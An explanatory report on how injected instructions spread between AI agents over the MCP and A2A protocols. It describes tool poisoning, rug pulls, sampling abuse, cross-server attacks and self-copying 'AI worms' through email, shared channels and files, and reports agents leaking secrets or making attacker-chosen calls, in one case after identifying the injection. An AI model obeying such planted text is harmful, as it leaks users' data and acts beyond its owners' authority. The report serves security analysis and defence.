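# How Injected Instructions Spread Between AI Agents Through Interoperability Protocols

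## What are agent protocols, and what would contagion through them be?

Agent protocols are public standards that let an AI agent from one organization use the tools, data and agents of another without custom code for each pairing. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Both carry text between organizations, and the language model inside an agent can mistake almost any text for an instruction. Someone who places an instruction where one company's agent will read it may therefore be able to affect what other companies' agents do. Contagion occurs when an instruction injected into one agent makes another agent act.

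### Why an agent can mistake text for an order

An agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, with some independence from its user. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program sends it text and checks the reply. If the reply is formatted as a request to use a tool, such as to search for a flight or send an email, the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

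At each turn of the loop, the model receives one long sequence of tokens (word fragments). It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps a web page that one of those tools fetched. Markers show where each piece begins, and developers train models to give some pieces priority over others, such as the user's request over text from a web page. The models learn this ranking imperfectly, and it sometimes fails. They have no built-in equivalent of a database's safeguard, which lets a programmer send the query and the customer's data separately so that nothing the customer types can become a command. Part of a language model's usefulness depends on not having this separation, because a user may reasonably ask an agent to do whatever an attached memo requests, and the agent then has to find its instructions in the data.

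Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent directly. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab on testing agents for weaknesses, includes the case in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content that a user has given it to process. The report also applies an older term from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. An agent with access to a company mailbox fits this description because an attacker can trick it into using that access without having the mailbox password.

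### MCP: from an agent to its tools

Anthropic released MCP on November 25, 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), it was meant to remove the need to build a custom connection between an AI assistant and each new data source.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. It creates a separate client to connect to each server. A server may run on the user's own machine or belong to a stranger on the internet. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers can offer tools (functions that the model can have executed), resources (data or documents for the model to read) and prompts (ready-made templates). Through a feature called sampling, a server that is handling a request may also ask the host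 to run text through the host's own model and return the answer. The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling in their July 2026 revision, but Model Context Protocol (2026) states that it will keep working in every version published within a year of that revision.

In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a user in New York wants to book a week in Barcelona.

1. The host collects a list of tools from its servers. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The host puts the list in front of the model.
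2. The model answers with a request for the flight-search tool, giving the two cities and the date. The client for that server passes the request on.
3. The server queries several airlines and returns the flights that it finds. The host adds them to the text that the model reads.
4. The model requests a calendar tool to block out the week, and then an email tool to send colleagues an out-of-office notice.

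Here the model receives text from the server both before any call (the description) and after it (the list of flights). The server's operator wrote the description, but the model treats it as trusted context, as Yang and colleagues point out.

MCP is designed to keep servers isolated. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the user's secrets from a server that tries to read them. It does much less against a server that supplies bad text, because the host also combines the context from all its clients. A sentence from the flight server ends up in the same sequence as the description of the email tool. If the model follows an instruction in that sentence, it can use the email tool even though the flight server has no access to it.

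### A2A: from one agent to another

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit host of open-source projects, that June. IBM Research had released a protocol for the same purpose, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March. IBM merged ACP into A2A at the end of August, as Blair and Segal announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with Block and OpenAI. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17, 2026.

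An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a public document in which its owner states who the agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The receiving agent may reply at once or open a task, a unit of work with an identifying number and a state such as "working" or "completed". The task's output is called an artifact. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), stresses that this design assumes the agent at the other end is opaque. Its partner sees a card, a task number and a series of states, but not its tools, memory, model or plan.

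In Ghumare's example, a planning agent needs a driving route and turns to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with. The planning agent fetches the vendor's card from a fixed address on the vendor's website, then sends a message asking for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The vendor's agent opens a task and reports that it is working. If it needs more detail, it can pause the task and ask for it. Otherwise it marks the task as completed and returns the route as an artifact. The vendor's agent chooses how to find the route, and in practice it will probably call MCP servers.

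Text flows both ways between agents, in requests and answers, and some of it consists of instructions by design. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* says agents can send each other "context, replies, artifacts, or user instructions". Refusing every outside instruction would be safe but would make an agent useless, so it has to distinguish the request that its partner's owner intended from one that entered the partner's text somewhere upstream. The message format does little to help. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", that records which side sent it. The side that asks for work sends as "user", even if the words came from a web page it read a minute earlier.

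The protocols are usually distinguished as they are in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), with A2A working across organizational boundaries and MCP connecting an agent to internal tools and data. This is a fine rule of thumb, but many MCP servers belong to outsiders, so MCP, like A2A, can bring text from outside a company into its agent. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025.

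It is harder to say how much traffic passes between companies over A2A. The figure of 150 organizations counts supporters, and it comes from the body that promotes the standard. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes some named deployments. In one, Huawei's phone assistant hands work to agents inside other companies' apps, with Tencent's WeChat among the first to take part. In another, a project of Google Cloud and PayPal, shopping agents and merchants' agents deal with each other on products, prices and deliveries. The same source also reports use in supply chains, without naming the firms.

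### Three companies and a product sheet

In an example supply chain, a retailer has a purchasing agent that watches stock levels and places orders, a supplier has a quoting agent that answers requests for prices, and a carrier has a booking agent that sells space on trucks. A2A connects the three agents, and each agent also connects to its own company's MCP servers. The purchasing agent uses these servers to reach the retailer's stock database and payment system. The quoting agent uses them to reach the supplier's price list, email and a folder of product sheets. The booking agent uses them to reach the carrier's timetable and the system that assigns trucks.

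In a normal exchange, the purchasing agent asks for a price on 400 garden chairs, delivered. The quoting agent looks up the chairs, asks the booking agent what delivery would cost, and returns a quote that covers both. Suppose someone outside all three companies gets an instruction into one of the supplier's product sheets, and the quoting agent reads that sheet while preparing the quote. Several different things could happen next, and discussions of "AI worms" tend to treat them as the same.

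The quoting agent may follow the instruction and email the supplier's price list to a stranger. This would be a successful prompt injection and would harm the supplier, but it would stop at one agent and not affect the retailer or the carrier.

Or the quoting agent may ask the booking agent to send the chairs to a different address, and the booking agent assigns a truck. The injected instruction has now made another company's agent act, which is a one-hop relay. A hop is one passage of an injected instruction from one agent to another that then acts on it. The relay can also run backwards. If the quoting agent copies the planted text into its quote, even without obeying it, the purchasing agent may read it there and pay into the wrong account.

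Self-replication also requires each affected agent to pass the instruction on, so that the next agent both acts on it and passes it on again, without further help from the attacker. The relay to the booking agent doesn't meet this condition, because the booking agent received only an ordinary-looking booking with a wrong address and has no instruction to pass on. A self-replicating instruction would have to be transmitted whole, including the part that makes each agent pass it on. It might then spread from the carrier's agent to the agents of the carrier's other customers. An attacker who plants the same sentence in the documents of fifty companies has carried out fifty separate injections, with no contagion among them.

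Malicious code that spreads as ordinary software is also distinct from contagion, even when the software serves agents. An MCP server is a program, and Yang and colleagues note that it can have the same flaws as any other, such as letting an outsider run commands on the machine. If all three companies install a server containing hostile code, the code runs whenever the program starts, regardless of any model's input or output. An injected instruction works only when a model follows it, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test trials in which the attack reached its goal. An injected instruction might also lead an agent to install a hostile package. In that case, the spread is contagion while it depends on agents acting on text, and ordinary malware once it depends on the code running.

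A hop counts only if the second agent acts on the injected instruction by calling a tool, sending a message or changing its result as the instruction demanded. Merely reading the instruction does not count, because the agent may ignore it or warn its user, and counting every agent that received it would exaggerate the attack's spread. The wording may change along the way, since agents summarize and rephrase, as long as the action traces back to the injected instruction. The misdirected truck is therefore a hop, even though the booking agent did exactly what its owner built it to do. Such cases are difficult to defend against because the message that causes the harm contains nothing odd.

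### What changes at a company's border

All of this could happen among three agents inside one company. Between companies, the first difference is that nobody owns the whole chain. An engineer who finds the bad product sheet can switch off the supplier's quoting agent within minutes, but not the retailer's or the carrier's agents. She has to work out whom to warn, and her employer may be reluctant to tell its customers.

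The agents also have different credentials. The quoting agent has no password for the carrier's truck system and can only ask the booking agent to use the system. This is a real barrier to a thief who wants to log in but a weaker one to an injected instruction, because A2A is designed to carry such requests and the booking agent acts with the carrier's full authority when it agrees to one.

The retailer's logs record the quote and the supplier's logs record the product sheet, but A2A's opacity prevents either company from seeing how the other's agent got from one to the other. MCP's maintainers have standardized labels that let software follow a single request from the host through a server to whatever the server calls next, but the trace still breaks off wherever a company doesn't share its part of the record.

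Each company also sets its own rules. The retailer may require a human signature on any payment above $5,000, while the carrier lets its agent accept any booking from a known customer, so an instruction that would fail at one company may succeed at the next. This variety can also help defenders. The companies may run different models with different standing instructions, so a sentence that fools the supplier's agent may have no effect on the carrier's.

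## How does an MCP server put instructions into an agent?

In the example, the supplier's quoting agent read the planted product sheet from a folder it accesses through an MCP server. Instructions can also arrive in the server's tool descriptions, in the result of any tool call and, with some hosts, in prompts that the server sends for the host's own model to run. The server can also change a tool description after the user has approved it. These routes differ in who writes the text and how much of it a person can see.

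### The description of a tool

Before it calls any tool, the model reads the descriptions of all available tools and their input specifications, which may also describe each input in words. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that MCP sets no limit on a description's length or content. They also read the code of eleven frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and found that all of them pass the description to the model unchecked.

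Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025 by getting two popular hosts, Claude Desktop and Cursor, to leak data. In an example from *The Model Context Problem*, an article on MCP's weaknesses, the user sees a simple calculator, but its description instructs the model to read the user's private login key and pass it along. The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the description stays in the model's input while the agent plans. The calculator's description can therefore influence tasks that involve no arithmetic.

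The server's operator writes the tool description, and the host decides how much of it to show the user. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven MCP clients and found that their safety depended mostly on which servers they trusted and what they validated. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes invisible characters that the model receives but the approval screen doesn't show. Hidden text may be less of a threat than it sounds, because Shaikh and Montaruli found that other kinds of invisible character failed in all 209 trials, while plain sentences often succeeded. The more common problem is probably that users don't read the description.

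Servers can also label a tool as, for example, "read-only" or "destructive", and hosts may use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the labels hints and warns hosts not to trust them unless they come from a trusted server. The labels may still influence models. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested the labels in WebMCP, a related protocol through which websites offer tools to agents. With a neutral description and no label, the attack failed on all three models tested. With only the read-only label added, it succeeded in 60% of runs with GPT-5.4 and in every run with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

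### Results and fetched documents

A hostile operator can also write an instruction directly into the result of a tool call. An honest operator can deliver one unknowingly, because many tools return text someone else wrote, such as a web page, an email or a product sheet. Resources, the documents a server offers for reading, can carry instructions in the same ways. When the operator is honest, the attacker needs no access to the server and only has to write something the server will later fetch.

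An MCP server can also put instructions in its error messages. Agents routinely show the model the error from a failed call so that it can try again, and *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* includes instructions disguised as advice on recovering from the error.

The user normally sees the agent's answer, and sees the raw result only if the host displays it. Someone who asks for a summary of a document probably won't read the document itself. *The Model Context Problem* describes a case in which this could have caused harm. In January 2026, Anthropic patched three flaws in its own MCP server for Git, a system that programmers use to store code. An attacker could have combined the flaws to run code on the user's machine, needing only a hostile README file in a repository that the user asked the agent to examine.

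### Sampling

An MCP server can use sampling to send a prompt to the host's model. The server's operator controls the whole prompt, and the server can mark it as coming from the "user".

The protocol leaves it to hosts to protect users. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a sampling request, and that applications let users read and edit the prompt first. A host can ignore both recommendations and still comply with the standard. The November 2025 revision increased the risk by allowing a server to ask that the model use tools while it answers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that neither Claude Desktop nor the coding assistants Cursor and Continue visibly distinguished a server's prompt from the user's own.

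The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecates sampling but does not remove it, so new software should not adopt it. In the deprecation proposal, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol wrote that few clients had ever supported sampling. They also called it the most security-sensitive of the three features being deprecated, because it opens a way to inject prompts and extract data. Under Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and the maintainers may keep it longer. The official Python library still implements sampling but now issues a warning, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*.

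The revision also changed how servers send sampling requests. Under the old rules, a server could send one whenever the connection was open. Under the new rules, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server answers a call with an "input required" result listing what it wants, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. In *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis for the security company Akamai written before the release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri expected the new rules to keep compromised servers from interrupting users with unsolicited prompts. That is an improvement, but a hostile server can still put a sampling request in its reply to an agent's call.

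Removal will not close the wider gap either. The maintainers advise servers that need a language model to call a model provider directly. Such a server then sends the host a finished result, and the server's operator still controls that text.

### A description that changes after approval

A server's operator can rewrite its tool descriptions after a user has approved them, a trick known as a rug pull. MCP allows such changes because honest developers also improve their tools. Model Context Protocol (2025) lets a server notify the client that its tool list has changed, and the client then fetches the new list.

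Nothing in this exchange proves that the new text is the text the user approved. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no mandatory signing or version pinning for tool descriptions, so a server that passes an audit may behave differently later. The July 2026 revision made change notifications opt-in for clients and gave every list a freshness period, during which clients can reuse a stored copy. These changes reduce traffic, but the changelog contains no new requirement to sign descriptions or to ask for the user's approval again when they change.

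A host could keep a fingerprint of each approved description and warn the user when the description no longer matches it. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did so. When they reported the problem, the maintainers of MCP's software library rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls". The maintainers are right that a notification the attacker controls protects no one. But reviewing calls only works if a harmful call looks harmful, and a user who sees a request to send an email may not know that a changed description prompted it. Three framework makers also rejected reports about how their software handles MCP servers. LangChain's developers said their library should pass on information exactly as it arrives, while Microsoft and deepset said users should connect only to servers they trust.

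An attacker who can replace a tool may not need to change its description. Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled a script on a web page, such as an advertising component, and used it to register a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one loaded. All three models used the malicious tool in every run. A model trained to spot suspicious instructions has little evidence of the attack, because it sees only one tool and the name is correct. However, the agents completed only 17% of their tasks, so most users would notice that something had gone wrong.

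### From one server to another, and to many companies

As in the flight-booking example, text from one server can lead the model to use another server's tools. Suppose the supplier's quoting agent also uses a currency converter run by an outside firm. If the converter's description includes an instruction to email the price list somewhere, the model can do so with the supplier's own tools. The email server then receives a properly formatted request from a known host.

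Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this attack in *Log-To-Leak*. They connected agents to a genuine service, such as GitHub or PayPal, and to a second server controlled by the attacker. A description on the second server contained instructions for the agent to finish the user's task and then record the exchange with the attacker's logging tool. The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B) on 555 tasks across five genuine servers. In the 18 pairings of model and server in which the tools worked properly, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. The completion rate for the user's task changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of those pairings, so a user who judged the agent by its work would have had little reason for suspicion. The attack depends on the host allowing the logging call without separate approval,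 so a host that asked the user to approve every call would give them a chance to stop it.

A server can also interfere with another server by reusing its tool names. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires only that a tool's name be unique within its own server, so a hostile server can offer a tool with the same name as one the agent already uses. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, rejects duplicate names. This check blocked 14 of the study's 45 attack scenarios before they reached any model, although its developers did not build it as a defence against poisoning.

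Many MCP servers run on the internet and serve many customers at once (multi-tenant hosting). *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a hostile operator's instructions enter the model's context whenever a client lists the server's tools. If the retailer, the supplier and the carrier all use the same currency converter, one edit to its description reaches all three agents the next time they refresh the list. Even if the firm behind the converter is honest, anyone who steals its publishing password can make the edit.

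An instruction delivered this way reaches many agents without spreading from one to another, like the same sentence planted in fifty companies' documents. Differences between companies' rules then offer less protection, because the attacker can try the sentence on every customer at once and needs only one agent to obey. A hop to another agent can then start from any agent that does. Caching may also prolong the exposure. The July 2026 revision lets a server mark its tool list as public, which permits shared intermediaries to store it, so a poisoned copy could stay in use for a while after the operator corrects the original.

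### Does MCP itself make the attacks worse?

An agent can read poisoned text without MCP, so Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much the protocol adds to the risk. They assembled 847 attack scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing test collections and writing 137 specifically for MCP. They ran these scenarios on five MCP servers: four for files, code, databases and workplace messages, and one hostile server of their own. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they gave the same models equivalent tools through direct function calls instead of MCP, and kept the attack text and prompting the same.

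| Attack in Maloyan and Namiot | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Instruction in a tool's result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server's text affecting another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling | no equivalent | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

Attacks also succeeded more often when more servers were connected. A hostile server succeeded in 47.8% of trials when it was the only server, and in 78.3% when it was one of five. With five servers, the attack spread to the operation of other servers 72.4% of the time. Telling the model never to move data between servers without the user's consent reduced cross-server success only from 61.3% to 47.2%. Forbidding all such movement reduced it to 8.7%, but agents then completed 61.8% of their tasks instead of 94.2%. Hosts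 don't forbid it because moving data between servers is much of what people want agents for. The researchers' proposed defence, AttestMCP, asks the user for permission instead.

There are several reasons not to rely on these numbers. They come from a single preprint on models that have since been replaced. The paper's headline claim, that MCP amplifies attacks by 23 to 41%, does not match its results, which show differences of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The headline range fits the second and third rows of the table but omits the first. As relative increases, the differences would be about 53% to 211%. The paper also contains errors about the protocol. It refers to version 1.0 of MCP, whose versions are named by date, and in its example servers declare support for sampling, which in MCP is a capability that clients declare.

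Maloyan and Namiot attribute the jump in successful cross-server attacks to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers. But tools that a program calls directly also put their text into one shared input, and the attack text was the same in both versions. It isn't clear why the same model would obey that text three times as often with MCP, unless the version without MCP kept its tools apart in some way that the paper doesn't describe. The study is decent evidence that cross-server attacks worked on the models of 2024, but much weaker evidence that MCP caused the increase.

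### Have newer models become harder to fool?

The standard early benchmark for tool poisoning is *MCPTox* (August 2025). Each test placed a poisoned tool among the genuine tools of a real MCP server, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. *The Model Context Problem* reports 1,312 cases on 45 servers, although *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports 1,348 cases. Of the 20 agents tested, the one built on OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%. Outright refusals were rare, at under 3% even for the most cautious model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

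More capable models tended to do worse on *MCPTox*. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) found the same with a different set of attacks. In that study, the five most capable models carried out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases, and GPT-4o did so almost every time. The suggested explanation is that a model trained to follow detailed instructions also follows those in a tool's description, while a weaker model sometimes fails to complete the attack because it can't manage all the steps. If this were the only factor, each new generation would be easier to attack, but the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

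Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models on 22–24 July 2026. They ran 18 models through eleven frameworks and a plain connection to the model, with 45 attack scenarios each, and executed the tool calls. Every agent had a harmless task, a genuine server, a hostile server and access to a file with a planted secret. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent a call that served the attacker's goal or if a request reached a trap the researchers had set up. By this measure, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. This is not a rate of completed thefts, because the researchers could confirm that the secret arrived in only about an eighth of those cases, partly because some of the attacker's tools were dummies that sent nothing.

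The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Nine of the twelve set-ups had pooled success rates between 23% and 26%, while rates across models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also below 2%, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5 was at 12.4%. Among Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more vulnerable, and newer ones are not always safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the differences most likely come from how much each developer invests in training models to resist injected instructions. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show it.

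The difference between 72.8% in 2025 and 0.4% in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different attacks and different methods. *MCPTox* counted the calls that a model tried to make, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli executed them. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more than 60% of the time in the first study and 3.6% of the time in the second. Developers do update models under the same name, but a gap that large suggests that much of it comes from differences between the tests. The comparison between older and newer Claude models is more informative, because they faced the same attacks in the same week.

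Those attacks, however, were fixed and drew on published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training. An attacker who adapts the wording to the model could succeed more often. Using misleading tool descriptions, Lee and colleagues got much higher success rates against two other 2026 models, 78% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.6, although a longer description full of compliance language never worked on the Claude model. Recognizing an attack also does not always prevent it. In four of the ten cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted anyway.

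Resistance has improved, but only in some developers' models and mainly against known attacks. A supplier whose agent runs on Claude Fable 5 may still send requests to a carrier whose agent runs on Nova Pro. If both companies use the same currency converter, both agents will receive the same tool description.

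## Can instructions spread through a shared workspace?

An instruction can pass between two agents that never exchange a message if one writes somewhere the other reads. Suppose the supplier and the carrier share a delivery log, a spreadsheet that both companies' agents can open. On Tuesday the supplier's quoting agent reads the planted product sheet and, following the instruction in it, adds a line to the log with a new address for returned goods. On Friday the carrier's booking agent opens the log to plan the next week's trucks and sends one to that address. The same thing could happen through a support ticket, a code repository, a chat channel or a mailbox, because they all store text that others read later.

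### How a stored instruction reaches a second agent

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes a route with three steps, in order. An agent writes text that an attacker has influenced to a place where it will persist, a model later reads it, and an agent then takes a risky action. The write and the read are ordinary tool calls, often made through MCP servers for services such as Slack or GitHub, though agents that share a disk don't need MCP. None of the steps requires A2A, so a company that refused every A2A connection would still be exposed through its shared workspaces.

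*APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared professional workspaces. In one case, an agent running on GLM 5.3 Flash had a statistics task to do, and a planted note in its files claimed that it first had to record the project's passphrase in the shared folder. The agent wrote the passphrase there and then completed the task correctly. Planted notes of this kind succeeded 67% of the time with that model.

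The delay makes the cause of a harmful action hard to find. When one agent messages another over A2A, the request and the action share a task number. In the delivery example, though, the carrier's records show only that its agent opened a spreadsheet and assigned a truck. The spreadsheet's history shows an edit by the supplier's authorized account, but not the product sheet that prompted it. An engineer would have to suspect a line written three days earlier, in a file that many people and agents had edited since. The attacker doesn't need to be around when the agents act. Zha and Wang looked at files that some agents reread on a schedule to check for work. An instruction in such a file can take effect at the next check.

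The second agent also acts with its own permissions. In Zha and Wang's example, one agent can use only files and messages, while another can run code. An attacker who can only get text to the first agent may still get the second to run code, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Access controls don't prevent this, because each agent does only what its owner allowed. Zha and Wang argue that reading a file is more dangerous for an agent than writing one, because the text can change what the agent decides to do next. Traditional security rules focus on who can change a file and restrict reading mainly to protect secrets.

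Zha and Wang examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could store text that a model would later read. They also report a three-hop chain across different frameworks. Outsiders can't yet check much of this, because they describe the models' obedience only as "high" or "lower" and withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes.

### Morris II and the email assistants

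*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) was the first to demonstrate this kind of spread, using email. The attack is called Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targets assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they store old emails in a database and look up the most relevant ones whenever they write something.

1. The attacker sends someone an email containing text that pushes the model to obey, tells it to copy the whole text into whatever it writes, and sets it a harmful task, such as listing private details from other emails.
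2. The recipient's assistant stores the email automatically.
3. Later, the recipient asks the assistant to draft an email to someone else. If the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background, the model may follow it and put both the text and the private details in the draft.
4. The recipient sends the draft, and the next person's assistant stores it.

Cohen and colleagues built their own email assistant instead of attacking a real product. They gave it 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence is public. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, the attack succeeded in about a fifth of replies and expanded drafts, meaning that the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, copied its text and leaked private data. The attack succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone, because the subject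 lines rarely resembled the attacker's email.

Retrieval was often the step most likely to fail. When the attacker's email opened with a paragraph about Enron from Wikipedia, the assistant retrieved it 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for an email that opened with general greetings. Both figures come from a setting that favored the attacker, because the assistant retrieved 70% of its database for each draft. In a separate test, which assumed that each assistant would retrieve the attacker's email, Cohen and colleagues passed the text through a chain of 20 simulated employees. The text kept copying itself and leaking data more than 90% of the time until the 11th step, and 40% to 80% of the time by the 20th, depending on how many other emails the model saw.

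Cohen and colleagues count an assistant as infected once its database contains the email. This is a looser standard than a hop, because an assistant that stores the email may never retrieve it, although it gets another chance with every draft. The leaked details go to whomever the user is writing to, not to the attacker, so the main harm is embarrassment. A user who reads the draft before sending it also has a good chance of spotting a block of strange text at the end.

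*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the work, renames the attack RAGworm and reports that each assistant infects 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one draft in five, this would take about 100 emails to different people, so the figure applies to a busy mailbox. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. Both versions are laboratory work, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they show the attack is feasible, not that a worm has spread uncontrolled through public email. It also explains that "zero-click", a label often applied to Morris II, means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant still has to store, retrieve and process the email automatically.

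Newer models can also copy injected text. In June 2026, OpenAI found self-replicating injections while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account. The attacker was GPT-Red, which OpenAI trains by rewarding successful attacks on other models. In the simplest case, an email from a personal trainer's assistant asked for replies in Spanish that quoted the whole email, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, did both, so its reply carried the same request to the next reader.

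In a Slack test, a GPT-5.5 agent followed a trail of messages away from its user's task, sent a word to a chosen recipient and forwarded the injected message. The hops in this attack, which CBINEWS calls multi-hop, are successive reads by a single agent. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. GPT-Red's goal was to make a model repeat the injection where others could read it, so these tests give little evidence of how often a second agent would obey the copy.

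### The DEF CON 34 study

Yildirim and Kultekin's *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, presented at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, measured whether a second agent acts on an instruction passed on by the first. The first agent reads a poisoned tool description on an MCP server and writes a "carrier", a piece of text containing the instruction, into a shared channel. The second agent later reads the channel during its normal work. Yildirim and Kultekin counted a success only if the second agent then made a tool call that its task didn't require.

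The instruction got through in 21 of 26 channel tests, all in sandboxes, and every type of channel carried it at least once. The tests cover a whole hop, from a poisoned description in one agent's input to an unintended action by another, and show that tool poisoning can start contagion.

The 81% success rate (21 of 26 tests) is not an estimate of how often such attacks would work in real companies, because the researchers chose the channels, models and attack text rather than sampling real deployments at random. Even in a random sample, 21 successes in 26 tests would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to about 90%. Yildirim and Kultekin note that results varied across models and configurations, but they don't specify which ones in their abstract. The five failures could therefore all come from one resistant model or be scattered at random. "At least once" is also easier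 to meet for a channel that faced several tests.

The researchers used MCParasite, a program they wrote and released as open source. *Test MCP agents for context-worm propagation*, by Trickest, a company that packages the program for its customers, lists Slack, GitHub and a local channel among the program's options, and OpenAI and Claude as model providers. This narrows down the likely models but doesn't identify the versions tested. AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) states that it publishes posters as submitted, so the result still needs independent replication. Other teams can run the program against their own agents.

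### Files that people pass on

In Yildirim and Kultekin's tests, both agents had access to the same channel. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants had no shared channel. The paper simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that had a private workspace and memory. The assistants read and wrote files when their users asked, and the users passed those files to each other. To spread, an instruction had to get from a file into one assistant's memory, from there into a new file on another subject, and then into the memory of the next person's assistant.

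The researchers ran 36 such groups twice for each of four models, starting each time from one planted file. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction spread from the first assistant to at least one other in 57% of runs and reached a chain of four assistants in 24%. These figures were 67% and 44% with Kimi-K2.6, 92% and 61% with GPT-OSS-120B, and 93% and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers counted an assistant as infected when its memory held the attacker's goal, but nearly all infected assistants also followed the instruction and sent their files to an outside address.

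The attack's main weakness is that it depends on that outside address, so a company that blocks uploads to unknown addresses would stop it. Models tend to summarize what they remember, and the instruction decayed when the assistants had to pass it on without help. The main version of the attack therefore told each assistant to send every new file through a service run by the attacker, which put a clean copy of the instruction back in. This means the attack isn't quite self-replicating. It was also expensive to develop. The researchers tuned the text separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. All the assistants in a group ran on the same model, so the results don't show whether the same text could spread from a company that uses GPT-5.6 Luna to one that uses Kimi-K2.6.

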